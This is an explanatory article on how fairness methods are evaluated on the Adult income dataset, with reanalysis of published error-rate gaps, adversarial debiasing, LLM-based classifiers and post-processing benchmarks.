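Researchers who propose a new way to narrow error-rate gaps usually test it themselves, often on Adult. They train their method and a few older ones, called baselines, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and report each one's accuracy alongside one or two gaps. Many methods have a setting for how heavily training penalises unfairness. Researchers can vary this setting to produce a series of models, then plot accuracy against the gap as a curve. A curve makes the comparison fairer because it shows how accurate each method is at the same gap. In a table with one row per method, a method may look accurate only because it left most of the gap in place.

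*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* already followed this format in 2019. The researchers used the two standard files, leaving out people with missing values, to train on 30,162 people and test on 15,060. They compared five neural networks at penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000. Their main method gives mistakes about high earners as much total weight as mistakes about low earners. At the highest strength, it made the overall error rate almost equal for women and men, while the other networks left a gap of about 12 percentage points. It also made more mistakes overall, which the researchers attribute to Adult having few high earners.

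### What recent papers report

More recent papers often replace the single fixed split with several random ones, which shows how much the results vary. They differ more in which gaps they measure. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proposes a training penalty, and *CAFP* proposes a form of post-processing. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) adapt boosting, which combines many simple rules into one classifier, in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*.

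| Work | Gaps reported on Adult | Form of the gaps | Repeats | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | True positive rate; demographic parity | Absolute, with standard deviations | 10 splits | Accuracy against demographic parity |
| Asiaee and Aryan | True positive rate; demographic parity | Absolute, with standard deviations | 10 random 80/20 splits | Accuracy against each gap |
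| *CAFP* | FPR and true positive rate merged into one average; demographic parity | Signed, with standard deviations and 95% intervals | Not stated | Balanced accuracy against demographic parity, as the threshold varies |

(Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners.)

The main comparison in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also covers only true positive rates. So three of these four papers leave out the false positive rate gap, and the fourth combines both gaps into one measure. Four papers are a small sample, and some recent methods target both rates. But a reader can't assume that a paper about fairness on Adult has measured equalised odds.

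### What a missing false positive rate can hide

The penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* measures how much the distribution of scores differs between women and men. On Adult, a neural network trained without a fairness penalty reached 85.6% accuracy, with a demographic parity gap of 16.5 points and a true positive rate gap of 8.4 points. A simpler penalty, on the difference between the sexes' average scores, cut the demographic parity gap to 1.3 points but raised the true positive rate gap to 20.2. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty cut the two gaps to 2.4 and 2.3 points respectively, with 83.3% accuracy.

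Those two small gaps imply that the FPR gap is probably large. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women with Adult's base rates, 304 men and 109 women are high earners. If a model finds 55% of the high earners in each group, it correctly picks 167 men and 60 women. If it also wrongly picks 5% of the low-earning men, or 35, it predicts 202 men positive in total. For a demographic parity gap of 2.4 points, it must then predict at least 178 women positive, and at least 118 of them will be low earners. The women's FPR is therefore at least 13%, against 5% for the men.

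The 55% and the 5% are invented, but they give an accuracy of 83%, like the published model's. The same arithmetic applies to any reasonably accurate model when base rates differ this much. The 32-point PPV gap reported for the new method in an appendix supports this reading. The researchers were aiming for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, and the method did well on both, but those results don't show that it came close to equalised odds.

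The same appendix reports results for the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. The method left a gap of 2.1 points in true positive rates, about the same as the new penalty, but its accuracy was 80.3%.

### Baselines that barely predict

Asiaee and Aryan modify AdaBoost, a standard boosting method. Each round adds a rule based on a single attribute and gives more weight to the people whom earlier rules misclassified. Before each round, they adjust these weights so that high-earning women and high-earning men have nearly the same total weight. A setting called the slack controls how much the two totals may differ. The table gives their results on Adult, with gaps in percentage points.

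| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4% | 18.5 ± 3.3 | 100 |
| Reweighing | 85.3% | 11.5 ± 3.4 | 100 |
| New method, slack 0.25 | 81.1% | 4.3 ± 3.0 | 10 |
| New method, slack 0.10 | 80.4% | 2.9 ± 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 76.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0 | – |

(Reweighing sets weights by sex and income once, before training. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the 10 splits.)

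In Asiaee and Aryan's comparison, the exponentiated gradient baseline most likely predicted that everyone was a low earner. Its 76.1% accuracy exactly matches the share of low earners in Adult, and neither its accuracy nor its gap varied between splits. On a German credit dataset, where 70% of people have the same label, it scored exactly 70.0%, again with no gap. Asiaee and Aryan write that exponentiated gradient reaches a smaller gap but loses more accuracy. If it gave everyone the same prediction, this comparison is weak evidence of how good their new method is.

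Labelling everyone a low earner gives 76.1% accuracy. AdaBoost improves on this by 9.3 points, and the new method by 5.0 or 4.3. The new method therefore loses about half of AdaBoost's improvement, which looks worse than a fall from 85% to 81%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the fairness weights. The new method stops when the latest rule does no better than chance on AdaBoost's original weights, which happened after about 5 or 10 rounds. A classifier built from so few rules might have a smaller gap even without the fairness weights. The comparison doesn't include AdaBoost stopped after the same number of rounds, which would have been a useful baseline.

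The smallest gaps in the table are close to what chance alone would produce. A fifth of Adult contains about 350 high-earning women, so a method with no true gap would still show an absolute gap of about 2 points on average. The 2.9-point gap at the tighter slack could be mostly noise.

Asiaee and Aryan apply their constraint to the training weights, and they state that it guarantees nothing about the fairness of the final predictions.

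### An average near zero

*CAFP* (Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions) takes a finished model that uses sex as an attribute, scores each person once as a woman and once as a man, and averages the two scores. The researchers applied it to three kinds of model and compared it with Hardt's post-processing. The table shows the average odds difference on Adult in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

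| Model | Unconstrained | With CAFP | With Hardt's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −9.6 (84.6%) | +0.8 (84.3%) | −0.2 (81.9%) |
| Random forest | −8.5 (84.1%) | −7.9 (84.5%) | −0.3 (81.4%) |
| XGBoost | −7.3 (86.9%) | −4.7 (86.8%) | +0.2 (84.4%) |

The researchers define this measure with absolute values, but some of the printed figures are negative, so they must be signed averages, in which two large gaps of opposite sign can cancel out. The researchers also define the equalised-odds gap but don't report it for Adult.

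CAFP keeps more accuracy than Hardt's method with all three models. With the random forest, though, CAFP leaves 93% of the original disparity, while Hardt's method closes the gap. CAFP probably removes so little because it changes the sex column, but the relationship column still indicates sex through the values "husband" and "wife".

The figures for the logistic regression, which looks like the clear success, are hard to reconcile. The researchers also tested that model with everyone's recorded sex swapped and no averaging, and the average odds difference was −9.1, close to the original −9.6. An ordinary logistic regression has a single weight for sex, so changing "woman" to "man" moves every score in the same direction. Each person's averaged score lies between their two scores. With one threshold throughout, the averaged scores must therefore give a result between −9.6 and −9.1, not +0.8.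 Either something else changed, such as the threshold, or one of the figures is wrong.

The researchers also derive an upper limit on the equalised-odds gap and recommend it for certifying models. They calculate the average change in scores when sex is swapped, separately for high and low earners, and halve the larger figure. This limit doesn't hold in general. If a model ignores the sex column, swapping sex doesn't change its scores, so the limit is zero. But the model could still infer sex from the relationship column and make mistakes at different rates for women and men.

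The printed standard deviations and confidence interval widths imply about 100 repeats on Adult. Single repeats of the logistic regression have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but with so many repeats, the confidence interval for the average is only about ±0.3 points. Every repeat draws on the same dataset, so the narrow interval doesn't show how far the result might move with a new sample of people.

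### Two ways to train against an adversary

Unlike the methods so far, adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict each person's sex from the main model's output. If the adversary succeeds, that output contains information about sex, and training changes the main model to remove it.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, applied this idea to Adult as follows:

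1. A layer of a neural network turns each person's attributes into 128 numbers.
2. One output of the network predicts income from these numbers.
3. The adversary, a second output, predicts sex from the same numbers. Training adjusts its own weights to make this prediction better.
4. Training adjusts the shared layer in two ways at once, to make income easier to predict and sex harder. For the second part, it reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient, the calculation of how each weight affects the adversary's error.

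A setting called λ (lambda) controls how strongly training removes information about sex. If the 128 numbers contained no such information, the income prediction couldn't depend on sex, which would give demographic parity.

Beutel and colleagues' main insight was that the choice of people shown to the adversary determines the fairness criterion. If the adversary sees only high earners, training removes differences between high-earning women and men, which corresponds to equality of opportunity. If it sees only low earners, the method targets the gap in false positive rates. Their experiments broadly supported this. Beutel and colleagues also found that showing the adversary equal numbers of women and men had a stronger and more stable effect than showing it a random sample, and that even 500 people were enough to have an effect. None of their versions targets equalised odds directly.

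Zhang and colleagues changed the adversary's inputs to the model's final score and the person's true label. The label alone partly predicts sex, since most high earners in Adult are men. The score helps the adversary only if it adds information about sex beyond what the label provides. If it adds none, the score is independent of sex given the true label, which is equalised odds.

At each step, training first improves the adversary. It then changes the main model's weights W by moving against this direction:

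∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the main model's loss (how wrong its income predictions are), L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ means the gradient with respect to W. The first term improves the income predictions. The second removes the part of that change that would affect the adversary's loss, so that learning to predict income can't lower it. The third term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α.

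Zhang and colleagues proved that this leads to equalised odds if training converges and the adversary is powerful enough. They acknowledge that the proof's assumptions fail in most uses of neural networks. On Adult, their first attempts often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Increasing α with the square root of the number of steps, while making the steps smaller, helped. They also warn that training can quickly go wrong with unsuitable settings.

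### Who paid for the smaller gaps

Zhang and colleagues trained their logistic regression with and without the adversary. The run without it gave the unconstrained counts used earlier. With the adversary, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, the FPR gap shrank from −6.7 points to −0.5, and the FNR gap shrank from +8.2 points to +1.1.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
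| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| FNR | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| PPV | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Total errors | 385 | 576 | 1,891 | 1,949 |

High-earning women gained almost nothing, as the model correctly identified 327 of them instead of 325. The FNR gap closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men, a case of levelling down.

The FPRs for women and men met at a value between their original ones. The model mislabelled 193 more low-earning women as high earners and 164 fewer low-earning men. As a result, almost half of the women it labelled high earners were low earners, and the PPV gap grew from less than 2 points to 26, as expected from the identity linking PPV to base rates.

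Accuracy for women fell from 92.9% to 89.4%, barely above the 89.1% that comes from predicting that every woman is a low earner. If the original scores were roughly calibrated, lowering the women's threshold enough to add 193 false positives would have added far more true positives than the two gained with the adversary. The adversary therefore seems to have made the model worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning women.

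The result is still slightly more accurate than the random relabelling calculated earlier (83.6%), and nobody's prediction depends on chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the remaining gaps could be due to sampling error. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero, was 0.25 for the FPR and 0.62 for the FNR. They concluded that the model nearly satisfies equalised odds. But the 95% interval for the FNR gap, calculated as before, runs from −3.3 to +5.4 points, so the data are also consistent with a true gap of 5 points, more than half of the original gap. The FPR result is more certain, with an interval from −1.4 to +0.4 points.

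The p-values and intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, and they don't describe a separate validation set for choosing the settings. They call their method touchy, so a second run could have given noticeably different gaps.

### A baseline that doesn't add up

Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of Beutel's method and concluded that their own equalised the error rates better. They printed these rates for Beutel's network:

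| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, without the adversary | 18.8% | 12.0% | +6.8 |
| FPR, with the adversary | 3.1% | 17.8% | −14.7 |
| FNR, without the adversary | 6.5% | 18.3% | −11.8 |
| FNR, with the adversary | 8.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 |

On these figures, Beutel's method narrowed the FNR gap and more than doubled the FPR gap, which could easily happen with a method that targets one rate at a time. But without the adversary, the FPR is higher for women and the FNR is higher for men, which is odd for Adult and the reverse of the pattern in Zhang's own unconstrained model.

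Beutel and colleagues reported the gaps between the sexes for their network without an adversary, but not the error rates for each sex. The absolute gap was 10.8 points for low earners (the FPR gap) and 5.9 points for high earners (the FNR gap). In Zhang's table, the FNR gap is the larger of the two, at 11.8 points, and the FPR gap is 6.8. Swapping the labels of the two rates would bring each gap to within about a point of Beutel's figure.

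Beutel's other figures allow a rough check. Their network was 82.3% accurate, so it misclassified 17.7% of people. They set the threshold so that the share of positive predictions matched the share of high earners in the training data, which makes false positives and false negatives about equally common, at 8.8% of people each. Since Adult's base rate is 24%, the overall FPR is about 12% and the FNR about 37%. If men had the higher FPR, as in Zhang's model, a gap of 10.8 points would mean an FPR of about 5% for women and 16% for men.

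The row that Zhang and colleagues labelled FNR, with 6.5% for women and 18.3% for men, fits these estimated FPRs well. The other row, with 18.8% for women and 12.0% for men, doesn't fit either label. Its rates are far too low for an overall FNR of 37%, and they are higher for women, while the estimated FPRs are higher for men.

The rates with the adversary are also doubtful because they imply that it raised accuracy, whereas Beutel and colleagues reported that their experiments mostly lowered it. With the usual mix of people in Adult's test file, accuracy would rise from 84.9% to 87.4%, or from 86.5% to 86.8% if the labels were exchanged. Exchanged labels are a plausible guess because they would explain the gaps, but they can't explain everything in the table.

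Even with correct figures, the comparison would be weak evidence about which kind of adversary is better, because the experiments differed in several other ways, any of which could change the gaps. Beutel and colleagues used a neural network, 8,140 test records and a threshold matched to the training data, and they averaged their results over 10 runs. Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression, 16,281 test records and a single run, and judging by their formulas, they appear to have used a threshold of 0.5.

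### Similar scores, different people

A table of accuracies and gaps can also hide which people a method affects. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an unconstrained neural network on half of Adult and tested it on the other half. They then applied several fairness methods, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy and fairness where they could. They published these error rates for two methods that aim at equalised odds:

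| Model | FPR, women | FPR, men | FNR, women | FNR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 2% | 11% | 43% | 35% |
| Zhang's adversarial training | 6% | 9% | 37% | 45% |
| Hardt's group thresholds | 5% | 7% | 43% | 46% |

Adversarial training reversed the FNR gap between women and men. The unconstrained network's FNR was 8 points higher for women and the adversarial network's was 8 points higher for men, so the absolute gap did not change. In Zhang's own results, Hardt's method also reversed the gap, leaving the women's FNR at 43% and raising the men's from 35% to 46%.

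Another table in the same study lists the absolute gaps in true positive rates as 3.8 points for the unconstrained network, 5.7 for adversarial training and 7.1 for Hardt's method. The rates above imply gaps of 8, 8 and 3 points, so Hardt's method narrowed the gap according to those rates but widened it according to this table. Averaging over several runs can't explain the mismatch for the unconstrained network, because the average of the absolute gaps can't be smaller than the gap between the average rates. Either the two tables describe different runs or one of them contains an error.

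The starting model also changed how the methods ranked on accuracy. With the neural network, Hardt's method was 83.3% accurate and exponentiated gradient 78.6%. When Krco and colleagues started from XGBoost instead, Hardt's method fell to 79.5% and exponentiated gradient rose to 86.1%, close to the unconstrained model's 86.6%.

Krco and colleagues then counted the people whose prediction differed from the unconstrained network's. They trained each method 10 times on Adult:

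| Method | Predictions changed in an average run | Changed in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| Hardt's group thresholds | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 16.4% | 0.06% |

With adversarial training, only about one in six of the people affected in a typical run were affected in every run. Exponentiated gradient was the least consistent, probably because its usual implementation picks one of its models at random for each prediction. Different methods also affected different people. On each of the study's five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

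Krco and colleagues argue that this makes the choice of method arbitrary for individuals. Someone might be refused a loan under one method and get it under another, or under a second run of the same method, although the published scores look alike. They found that the changes mostly affected people whose original score was close to the threshold, where small differences in training matter most. Retraining the unconstrained network would probably also change some of these predictions. The study doesn't measure how many, so it can't separate the instability caused by the fairness methods from that of neural networks in general.

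## Independent benchmarks of many methods

Researchers who test their own method also choose the methods to compare it with, the settings and the gaps to report. An independent benchmark removes much of this freedom by comparing many methods on the same data under the same rules, though the rules can still favour some methods.

### Sixteen methods on Adult

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional fairness methods with eight that prompt a large language model. They used six tasks: Adult and COMPAS, each by sex and by race, and a credit card default dataset by sex and by age. They ran each method three times, each time training on a random 80% of the people and testing on the rest.

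The conventional results below are for Adult by sex, averaged over four kinds of model (logistic regression, random forest, support vector machine and neural network). Gaps are absolute differences in percentage points.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Mean of the two gaps | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 84.9% | 9.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Correlation Tuning | weakens the link between sex and income in the training data | 84.5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
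| LTDD | removes the parts of other attributes that are associated with sex | 84.4% | 12.0 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| FairMask | adjusts the recorded sex before classification | 84.9% | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Adversarial training | Zhang and colleagues' method | 84.1% | 21.8 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| MAAT | combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 84.4% | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| MirrorFair | adds a model trained on data with everyone's sex swapped | 84.7% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
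| Post-processing | Hardt and colleagues' method | 82.6% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Reject option | changes uncertain predictions near the threshold | 77.6% | 15.7 | 11.8 | 7.9 |

The last column doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the two before it. Twice the mean of two numbers is their sum, so

FPR gap = 2 × mean gap − gap in true positive rates

For the unconstrained models this gives 2 × 8.6 − 9.6 = 7.6 points, and for adversarial training 2 × 11.7 − 21.8 = 1.6 points. The subtraction is valid for averages because Li and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. Rounding can shift each result by at most 0.15 points.

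Adversarial training therefore almost closed the FPR gap while more than doubling the gap in true positive rates. Absolute gaps don't show which sex ended up with the higher rate, but the other published figures do. The method was 84.1% accurate, and the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners was 73.9%. With a base rate of 24.8%, only an overall true positive rate of about 54% and an overall FPR of about 6% fit both numbers. If women had the lower true positive rate, the model would have predicted "high earner" for women at least 11 points less often than for men. The reported difference is 4.8 points. That fits if the model found about 72% of high-earning women and 50% of high-earning men, with a slightly higher FPR for women too. (The same calculation for the unconstrained models, with both rates lower for women, gives a difference of 18.2 points, against a reported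 18.1.)

The FNR gap therefore reversed and grew, from about +10 points to about −22, assuming that it had the same direction in every run. Krco and colleagues also saw adversarial training reverse this gap, though by much less. By the same calculation, reject option classification reversed it too, and labelled so many people high earners that its accuracy barely exceeded that of calling everyone a low earner.

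The smallest gaps in the table are too close to rank. The test sets contain only about 330 high-earning women, so a method with no true gap in true positive rates would still show a gap of about 2 points by chance. The order of Correlation Tuning (2.8 points), post-processing (3.7) and MirrorFair (4.3) could easily change in another three runs.

### Asking a language model for someone's income

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, as a classifier. They turned each person's record into a list of attributes in words and asked the model whether the person earned more than $50,000. Except in the baseline, the prompt also contained 16 solved examples from the training data. The methods differ in how they choose these examples. FCG, the most elaborate, groups similar people and then searches for a set of examples that gives accurate and fair predictions.

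| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Mean of the two gaps | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 17.9 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| Random | 77.5% | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Some labels deliberately reversed | 70.3% | 15.5 | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Half women, half high earners | 78.0% | 9.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| All women, half high earners | 77.1% | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| All women, all high earners | 79.7% | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
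| FCG, half women, half high earners | 81.7% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| FCG, all women, half high earners | 80.4% | 19.6 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| FCG, all women, all high earners | 82.9% | 13.6 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The first FCG row has smaller gaps than most of the conventional methods. But its accuracy figures imply that it found only about 36% of high earners, compared with 57% for post-processing and 61% for the unconstrained models, and error rates have less room to differ between groups when a model seldom predicts "high earner".

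Averaged over all six tasks, the gap in true positive rates was 60% smaller for the conventional methods than for the prompts. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from one task, COMPAS by race, where the gap averaged 49 points for the prompts and 9 for the conventional methods. On Adult by sex, the average gaps were nearly equal, at 10.3 points for the prompts and 9.3 for the conventional methods, but the conventional methods were clearly more accurate, at 83.4% against 78.5%.

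Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with four larger language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On average, these were less accurate than GPT-4o-mini and had a larger gap in true positive rates, with 76.6% accuracy and a gap of 14.4 points across the eight prompting methods. GPT-5 was more accurate without examples (83.3%) than with them (75.0% on average), but its gap without examples was 31.6 points.

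### What a balanced test set changes

Earlier papers had reported good results for the same prompting methods. Li and colleagues noticed that those papers used balanced test sets, with equal numbers of high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men. They tested the prompts on 512 people from Adult in balanced proportions and on 512 drawn at random. The table gives averages over all nine ways of prompting, in percentage points.

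| | Balanced | Random |
|---|---|---|
| By sex: demographic parity gap | 7.4 | 16.2 |
| By sex: gap in true positive rates | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| By sex: mean of the two error-rate gaps | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| By race: demographic parity gap | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| By race: gap in true positive rates | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| By race: mean of the two error-rate gaps | 7.3 | 11.6 |

They conclude that balancing can improve measured fairness by 36% to 138%. These percentages are how much larger the gaps were on the random sets than on the balanced ones: 36% for the mean of the error-rate gaps, 50% for true positive rates and 138% for demographic parity. Relative to the random sets, balancing shrank the gaps by 27%, 33% and 58%, respectively.

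The effect on demographic parity is a matter of arithmetic. The share of a group that a model predicts positive is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR

A model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes satisfies equalised odds exactly. With Adult's usual base rates, it predicts 11% of women and 22% of men positive. In a balanced set, where both base rates are 50%, the same model predicts 32.5% of each sex positive, so the demographic parity gap disappears.

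Error-rate gaps shouldn't change like this, because each rate covers only people of one group with one true label. Including more high-earning women doesn't change the share of them that the model is expected to miss, but it reduces the sampling error. A balanced set of 512 people has 128 high-earning women, while a random one has about 19. If race is split into white and non-white, the random set has about 11 high-earning non-white people. Since the published gaps are absolute, more noise makes them larger on average. With a true positive rate of 60% and no true gap, the average measured gap would be about 5 points on a balanced set, compared with about 10 points by sex and 12 by race on a random one.

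Noise could therefore explain much of the increase by race, and the random-set gap by sex (8.9 points) is no larger than chance would produce. Li and colleagues report that most of the differences between the two settings are statistically significant, but they pool 27 results per setting, from nine methods and three repeats. Every method probably ran on the same three samples. If so, one unusual sample would shift nine results at once, and the test overstates the evidence.

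For measuring equalised odds, a balanced set is the better use of 512 test records, provided that its records are drawn at random from each of the four combinations of group and income. It gives misleading results for accuracy, PPV and demographic parity, which all depend on the base rates. It would also distort the error rates of any method that uses the test set to choose its threshold, for example to match the share of high earners.

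Even on a balanced test set, a model can show no gap between groups because it can't do the task. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested three language models with one or two billion parameters on 1,000 people from Adult, balanced by race and income. Without examples, two of the models were exactly 50% accurate and had no gap between black and white people, as happens when a model gives everyone the same answer. With four balanced examples, they reached about 65% accuracy and had equalised-odds gaps of 11 and 12 points. The gaps depended more on how the examples were chosen than on which model was used.

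### Giving the language model more data

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, continuing their training on the whole training set of about 36,000 people rather than giving them only sixteen examples. This worked much better. GPT-4o-mini reached 87.1% accuracy on Adult, with a gap of 5.5 points between men and women in each error rate. When they applied FairMask to the training data before fine-tuning, accuracy was 86.7%, with a gap of 1.6 points in true positive rates and 3.2 in false positive rates.

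No conventional method in the study matches that row on Adult, since even the unconstrained models were only 84.9% accurate. But Li and colleagues left out boosted decision trees, and XGBoost reached almost 87% in two of the studies described earlier. They also used a single data split for fine-tuning, so the three repeats don't show how the result would vary with different people. The language model may also have seen Adult before, because the data have been public since 1996. Across all six tasks, fine-tuning was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of the 18 comparisons. It cost about $8 and took about an hour of training per task and method.

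Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, use the language model differently. Companies such as OpenAI don't release the internal workings of their best models, so researchers can't retrain them freely, but they can often see how probable the model considers each answer. The method uses those probabilities as follows:

1. One prompt describes a person, leaving out sex and race, and asks whether the person is a high earner.
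2. Two more prompts ask for the person's sex, first supposing that the income is high and then supposing that it is low.
3. Together the answers give four probabilities, one for each combination of sex and income. A logistic regression corrects them against people whose sex and income are known.
4. A conventional fairness method trains a small classifier on these four numbers alone.

A classifier that can't see someone's sex needs an estimate of it to even out error rates between the sexes. When Xian and colleagues left out such estimates, the results were worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions were on three of their five datasets, including COMPAS.

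On Adult, they scored each approach by the area under its curve of accuracy against the gap, with extra weight on small gaps. For equalised odds, the four probabilities from the Llama 3.1 models gave the best trade-off when there were fewer than about 1,000 people to train on. With more training data, their results stopped improving, and a classifier trained on Adult's ordinary columns overtook them. With the most data, the best results came from the language model's embeddings, the thousands of numbers that represent a person inside the model, which are available only from open models. The method therefore suits datasets with a few hundred labelled records better than Adult, which has tens of thousands.

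### Two errors in earlier comparisons

In Li's table, post-processing lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while MirrorFair lost 0.2. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that such comparisons are usually unfair to post-processing, though this one seems to support the common belief that adjusting a finished model is simple but loses more accuracy than necessary.

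The methods start from different models, so a new method built on boosted trees may beat a post-processed logistic regression merely because boosted trees predict better. The methods also leave gaps of different sizes. Post-processing usually closes the gaps completely, because the standard software only offers exact equality, while most training methods leave some of the gap and keep more accuracy as a result.

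An invented example contains both errors:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85% | 8 points |
| The same, post-processed | 82% | 0 |
| New method, using boosted trees | 84% | 4 points |

The new method looks two points better than post-processing. To find out why, Cruz and Hardt would take its scores and choose a threshold for each group that maximises accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing, since it roughly reverses post-processing. If it gives 87% accuracy, the new method's scores were better than the logistic regression's to begin with. They would then post-process those same scores just enough to bring the gap down to 4 points. If the result is 85% accurate, the new method's way of enforcing fairness loses a point of accuracy compared with choosing thresholds.

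The usual method must be extended to allow a chosen gap in error rates between groups. The groups' false positive rates may then differ, as may their false negative rates, but neither difference may exceed the chosen gap. Finding the most accurate combination of rates is still a linear program, and Cruz and Hardt published free software for it. In their illustration, allowing a gap of 5 points made random predictions unnecessary.

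They tested the idea on five prediction tasks from recent census surveys, including ACSIncome, a newer and much larger counterpart of Adult. For each task they proceeded as follows:

1. They paired four ordinary kinds of model with five fairness methods, where the software allowed it. With the ordinary models on their own, this made 20 combinations. They trained each one 50 times with random settings, for 1,000 models in all.
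2. On separate validation data they unprocessed all 1,000 and picked the single most accurate one.
3. They post-processed that one model to every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
4. On test data they compared the resulting curve with the 1,000 original models.

They did this once with four racial groups and once with two, and added MEPS, a national survey of medical spending, for a total of 11,000 models. In all 11 experiments, the post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of the gap, within the margin of error. A theorem from Hardt's 2016 paper makes this unsurprising if the best model's scores are close to the true probabilities. None of the experiments produced a case like Woodworth's counterexamples.

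Training for fairness may still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may give such methods an advantage, since some take at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Other researchers have proposed that fairness constraints can make a model less sensitive to wrong labels. In practice, it makes sense to find the best scores available, whatever method produced them, and then set the thresholds.

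The experiments don't include Adult, and they compare racial groups rather than women and men. On MEPS, which is about as large as Adult, the margins of error were wide, so a modest advantage for another method could have gone unnoticed. The law may also forbid setting different thresholds for different groups. Neither author is neutral. Hardt co-invented post-processing, although Cruz also co-invented one of its stronger competitors, a fair version of boosted trees called FairGBM.

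Li and colleagues make the same mistake of comparing methods at different gaps. They also seem to use a weak form of post-processing. They describe a method that changes output labels, which suggests random relabelling, the form that works without scores. When applied to Zhang's counts earlier, random relabelling reduced accuracy by 2.4 points, almost the same as in Li's table. If we assume, for illustration, three false positives per true positive, moving the women's threshold on the same counts until the FNRs matched would have reduced accuracy by only about 0.6 points and left an FPR gap of 3.6 points. That is much closer to MirrorFair's trade-off. Li and colleagues didn't test thresholds with a permitted gap, so their benchmark can't show whether that approach or MirrorFair is better on Adult.

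### Later tests of post-processing

Several later studies bear on Cruz and Hardt's result, though none of them is an exact replication on Adult with equalised odds.

The closest benchmark is *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), which uses Adult but measures demographic parity rather than equalised odds. It tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds for two groups on the scores of a logistic regression and kept the best. At every level of fairness, these were more accurate than an algorithm that trains for accuracy and fairness together. However, the paper chose the thresholds on the same 40,222 people it used for testing, which makes the thresholds look slightly better than they are.

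*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) looks at equalised odds on ACSIncome. It trains a model with a fairness penalty until the gap reaches a set level, then post-processes the model. The combination's results mostly fell between those of the two methods used alone. If training had improved the scores in a way that thresholds can't, the combination should have beaten both.

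*Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses synthetic training data, generated to reveal little about any real person. Post-processing again gave the largest reduction in bias for a given level of performance, and did so more reliably than changing the data or the training. Reject option classification was the most consistent post-processing variant in this study, although it overshot badly on Adult in Li's study. The calibration-preserving method of Pleiss and colleagues was the most erratic.

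In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's software, on the census tasks and a small school dataset, but not on Adult. On a task about public health insurance, they limited how far any group's share of positive decisions could differ from the overall share, by sex, age and race separately. At the strictest limit, post-processing had 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for an unconstrained model. Exponentiated gradient, the only other method to meet the limit, fell to 50%.

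The order reversed when they evaluated scores. They used the AUROC, the chance that a random positive person scores higher than a random negative one. Post-processing scored about 69%, compared with 81% for the unconstrained model and for a training penalty from the FAIRRET family. Post-processing turns scores into yes or no, so it discards the finer information that someone reading the scores, such as a loan officer, might want. (The FAIRRET penalties are the benchmark authors' own work.)

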